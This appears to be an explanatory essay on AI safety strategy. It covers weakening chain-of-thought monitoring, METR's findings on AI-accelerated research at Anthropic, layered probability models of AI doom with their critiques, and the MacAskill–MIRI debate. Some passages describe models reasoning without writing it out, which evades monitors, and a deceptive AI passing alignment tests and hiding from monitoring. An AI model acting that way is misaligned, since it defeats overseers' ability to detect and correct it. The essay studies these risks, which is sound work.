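Developers have also relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this check is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a reason to doubt that the failure rate in the generation arithmetic will fall on its own. Tools that look inside models would have to improve faster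 than models' ability to reason without writing. AIs could speed up work on these tools and measure progress by whether the tools find planted faults, so this is one of the more promising jobs for early automated researchers.

### Whether safety research can keep up

The time available for this work may be shrinking. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers go faster.

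METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Anthropic's staff disagree about that share.

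If this is right, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from doubled progress to estimate how much more. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress means finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labour, and if both matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Cotra had not seen the removed evidence, and says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

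Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's part in this is smaller, because a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's analysis, counting this power separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

This matters because safety research also depends on experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With ten times the labour and the same computing power, research goes about 3.5 times as fast. If a company also doubles the computing power for capability research but not for safety research, capability research goes about 4.8 times as fast. Safety researchers could then fall behind even with the same AI helpers.

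Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how AI companies allocate computing power, how much research AIs do and how well people oversee them.

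Even speeding up safety and capability research equally wouldn't be enough if safety research started out behind. Suppose that without AI help, dangerous AI would be six years away and alignment would need 12 years of research. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI will arrive in three years, when alignment research is half finished, just as it would have been without the help. To finish in time, safety research would have to go four times as fast, whereas twice as fast would have been enough if capability research hadn't sped up.

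Judgements of danger can also lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. When progress is twice as fast, as much changes during a three-month delay in noticing as used to change in six months.

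There is still time to use the plan as intended. METR found that AIs are not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, so people still lead that work and can check much of it. They could first direct AIs to fix the faults they can measure and to build better tools for checking, and slow capability research meanwhile. The post suggests that if AIs that can do the research run short of time, they might be able to arrange a short pause, and that even one year of automated research might equal more than ten years of human work. MIRI wants to halt much earlier, which would leave the work mostly to people, who are slow. Far more capable AIs could help during a later halt, but only if people can already trust what those AIs tell them.

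## How several imperfect safeguards combine

A halt, human control and a chain of aligned AIs could each fail, but humanity may need only one of them to work. Several unreliable safeguards can be quite reliable together, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues use this idea to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity.

### Four layers of safety

Their model has four layers:

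- Technical limits: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- A ban: people could build such an AI but forbid the research.
- Alignment: powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AIs have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

This is a "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every slice has holes and a disaster happens only where the holes line up. By doom, Cappelen and colleagues mean that humanity fails to survive, in the full sense, over the next few thousand years. Doom requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is

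P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(B fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and B fail) × P(O fails | T, B and A fail)

where T, B, A and O are the layers in order and the vertical bar means "given that".

Cappelen and colleagues apply the formula to five imaginary people who give the layers different chances of success. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives each person's result when the chance that alignment succeeds is set to zero.

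| | Technical limits | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Doom without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 43% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 60% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 73% |

Even if alignment were certain to fail, the moderate optimist would give humanity an 87.5% chance of surviving, and the pessimist would give it 27%. Alignment in this model requires much less than perfect values, since an AI that ignores people and leaves them alone would count as aligned. The narrowness of the target therefore affects only the probability in the alignment column. If small errors in an AI's goals are deadly, that probability should be low, but the other three layers could still save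 people.

Because the formula multiplies each layer's chance of failure, moderate disagreements about each layer lead to a huge disagreement about the result. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of holding, and so gets a chance of doom 6,561 times lower.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and put the chance of doom at 5% or more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that technical limits or a ban will prevent powerful AI. Alignment and oversight together must then work in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the chance of doom below 5%.

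Technical limits are the only layer that would require no human action. One argument for them is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AIs of roughly human ability could also threaten humanity. The rapid progress of 2026 gives little sign of a limit below that level. If the moderate optimist put the chance of technical limits at 5% instead of 50%, the estimated chance of doom would rise from 6.25% to 11.9%.

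### Layers that fail together

Each number in the formula has to be the chance that a layer works if all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. The second company's number is the chance that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't. If a storm would keep both boats in harbour, that chance is much lower than the second company's usual success rate.

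Suppose each of the four layers fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail 6.25% of the time. If one cause always makes them fail together, the chance of doom is 50%, the same as with one layer.

The truth could easily lie in between. Suppose each layer fails 20% of the time in careful futures and 80% of the time in reckless ones, and the two kinds of future are equally likely. Each layer still fails half the time overall. But all four fail in 41% of the reckless futures and almost none of the careful ones, so the overall chance of doom is about 21%.

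| | Chance of working, taken alone | Chance of working if all earlier layers failed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 50% | 50% |
| Second layer | 50% | 32% |
| Third layer | 50% | 24% |
| Fourth layer | 50% | 21% |

The formula gives the correct 21% with the numbers in the right-hand column, but with those in the middle column it gives 6.25%, which is much too optimistic. When the first layer fails, people learn that they are probably in a reckless future, so they should expect less from the other layers.

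Racing between companies or countries is one plausible reason several safeguards might fail together. It makes a ban harder to agree on, gives developers less time for alignment and tempts them to cut back on oversight. A deceptive AI could also cause several failures, by passing alignment tests, avoiding the accidents that might lead to a ban and hiding from the people monitoring it.

Cappelen and colleagues first say that the challenges to each layer are "structurally independent" of the others, but later accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people is hard both to align and to control, and human error can undermine either layer.

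One layer can also weaken another by working well. In a scenario Cappelen and colleagues describe, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose better monitoring raises the alignment fan's estimate of the chance that oversight succeeds from 40% to 45%, but also prevents accidents that might have prompted a ban, so the chance of a ban falls from 20% to 10%. The chance of doom then rises from 21.6% to 22.3%.

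### Ways to survive that nobody listed

The formula counts only the ways to survive that somebody has thought of. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that it therefore gives only an upper bound on the chance of doom. For example, many powerful AIs might have different goals, with most of them misaligned and outside human control, but none able to take over because the others would stop it. People would survive even though no layer had worked in the ordinary sense.

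Adding a fifth layer called "anything else" makes the list logically complete, but it doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of a set of events without some idea of what they are.

Dung proposes combining this method with the older one, which lists ways AI could destroy humanity and estimates their probabilities. Because the older method misses some of these ways, it gives a lower bound on the probability of doom. If that lower bound is higher than the upper bound from this method, at least one estimate must be wrong.

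Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. They are also willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth way to survive.

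The effect of an unlisted route depends on its chance of saving people after everything else has failed. If that chance is 10%, the alignment fan's estimate falls from 21.6% to 19.4%, and if it is 50%, the estimate falls to 10.8%. The party comparison suggests a low chance, but people have much less experience with superintelligence than with parties.

The result is an upper bound only if the other inputs are right. Overrating alignment, or forgetting that the layers could fail together, can produce an estimate far below the true risk. The omission Dung describes makes the estimate too high, while ignoring a common cause of failure makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

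### Harm that builds up slowly

The model also assumes that one successful layer ends the danger. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubts this for harms that accumulate. Her example is financial crises, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. Regulators saw little reason to worry, because a bank that ran short could borrow from the others. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could bring down the whole system.

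AI could make society fragile in a similar way if governments, companies and armies all depended on connected AI systems. A technical limit on more powerful AI would not remove this danger, because the AIs below the limit might be enough to cause it.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definitions cover such cases. If fairly weak AIs caused human extinction over hundreds of years, they were powerful enough to threaten humanity, so the technical limit didn't hold. The formula then still works, but the first layer is harder to satisfy because it can fail even if nobody builds a superintelligence. If the moderate optimist therefore lowered that layer's chance of holding from 50% to 40%, the chance of doom would rise from 6.25% to 7.5%.

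Slow harm also makes a ban less likely, because there may be no accident to prompt one until it is too late. Vredenburgh adds that even a cautious government might not impose one. Suppose a government refuses any new use of AI that carries more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each new use carries 0.1%. It would approve every one, and after a hundred the total risk would be about 9.5%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a government should also count how each approval makes later ones more likely, and should stop when the accumulated risk gets too high. They agree that politicians may not do so. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well whole social systems would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with banks.

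Vredenburgh's other objection is that people might survive but live very badly. If AIs compete with people for resources, the average human life might become so poor that she would consider the result as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition leaves this out, though they doubt it is likely. They can imagine people keeping control of AIs only by spending so much on it that everyone else's living standards fall to subsistence. Oversight would have worked, and the result would count as survival under the model, but few people would call it a good future.

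### How one estimate reached 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar calculation in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It has five ways to avoid catastrophe, and each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent (10%).
- Ordinary training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%).
- Researchers find better alignment methods in time (70%).
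- A near miss frightens people into shutting dangerous AI down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger considers even this risk appalling, and separately estimates the risk of humans misusing AI at about 8%.

Harms thinks the method helped produce the low number. He accuses the blogger of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who commit it don't update enough on the failure of earlier stages, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and give middling probabilities to every stage, so almost anything looks unlikely if it is divided into enough stages.

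The same mistake can make doom look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these hopeful-sounding guesses imply a 63% chance of doom.

The blogger replies that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. The blogger adds that each of the five probabilities explicitly assumes the earlier failures. Each probability should assume them, but the blogger's reasons don't always do so. To support the third stage, for example, the blogger suggests shaping an AI's motives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms objects that the third stage matters only if much of this has already failed.

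The two alignment stages together imply a 91% chance of success. Someone asked about alignment only once might answer 70%, which would raise the chance of doom from 2.6% to 8.6%. The difference comes entirely from splitting alignment into two stages and giving each the same optimistic estimate.

Harms also divides the near-miss stage into five conditions. The AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the stage works 33% of the time instead of 60%, which raises the blogger's estimate to 4.4%. Harms knowingly uses the device he criticises, and his number is no better grounded than the blogger's. The conditions are also related, since an AI frightening enough to unite the world would be hard to miss.

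He would prefer just two stages: people might not build a superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. This separates what people can decide from what would happen to them otherwise. If nobody ever refused to build a superintelligence or ever shut one down, the blogger's other numbers would imply a 7.2% chance of catastrophe. That is fairer to compare with MIRI's 90%, which also assumes that governments don't act.

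### Which numbers matter most

The table starts from the blogger's estimate and replaces one chance of failure at a time with 95%, as a pessimist might.

| Changed to a 95% chance of failure | Blogger's chance of failure | New chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.6% |
| Not building superintelligence | 90% | 2.7% |
| Alignment through ordinary training | 30% | 8.2% |
| Alignment through better methods | 30% | 8.2% |
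| Both kinds of alignment | 30% each | 26% |
| Shutdown after a near miss | 40% | 6.2% |
| AI's inability to win | 80% | 3.1% |
| All five | as above | 77% |

The pessimist's final estimate is about 30 times the blogger's. Their disagreement about alignment accounts for a factor of ten, and their disagreement about the chance of a shutdown for a factor of 2.4. They differ little on whether someone will build a superintelligence or whether it could win. They would therefore narrow the gap most by finding out how well alignment methods carry over to much more capable AIs, and whether near misses lead governments to act.

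People can change both. Cappelen and colleagues note that the chance of doom under a particular safety strategy may be more useful for making decisions than a single overall estimate. Harms objects to treating a possible ban as a reason for calm, since a ban will happen only if enough people work for it.

### Many partial measures or one halt

The philosopher William MacAskill and a critic on MIRI's staff argued about strategy. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each help a little. He thinks the halt proposed in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is extremely unlikely to happen and could backfire by letting trailing developers catch up, which would leave more developers in the race if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also worries that calling for a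 halt could make people give up. He describes failing to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, because they thought AI safety meant stopping AI.

The critic first thought MacAskill was telling governments to sit back. MacAskill replied that he supports monitoring computing power and wants people to be able to slow AI down later. They still disagree about whether partial measures would accomplish much. The critic calls most of today's methods shallow patches that will fail under pressure, and says gradual progress helps only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

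If ten measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they cut a 40% risk to 14%. A campaign for a halt that has a 10% chance of success, and removes all the risk if it succeeds, cuts the same risk only to 36%. But if the risk is 90% and each measure removes only a hundredth of what remains, the ten measures and the campaign each leave a risk of about 81%. So MacAskill and his critic could each be choosing sensibly given what they believe about the measures.

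The ten measures might also share a weakness. The critic shares MIRI's doubt that tests on an AI too weak to take over reveal much about one that could. If every measure depends on such tests, they could all fail together. In the first example, a 50% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten useless would raise the remaining risk from 14% to 27%. That is still lower than the 36% the campaign would leave, but adding the campaign to the ten measures would become more valuable, because a halt could work even if the flaw existed.

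MacAskill questions the confidence that such work will fall short, especially if AIs of roughly human ability help with it and people use control or deals to gain time. The critic asks why anyone should be confident enough in its success to forgo a halt. Much depends on how fast AI improves once it can do all the research itself. MacAskill's best guess is that AI would then make three to five years of progress in one year, but he sees a 10–20% chance of a much faster acceleration, which would leave people little time to notice and replace a failed measure.
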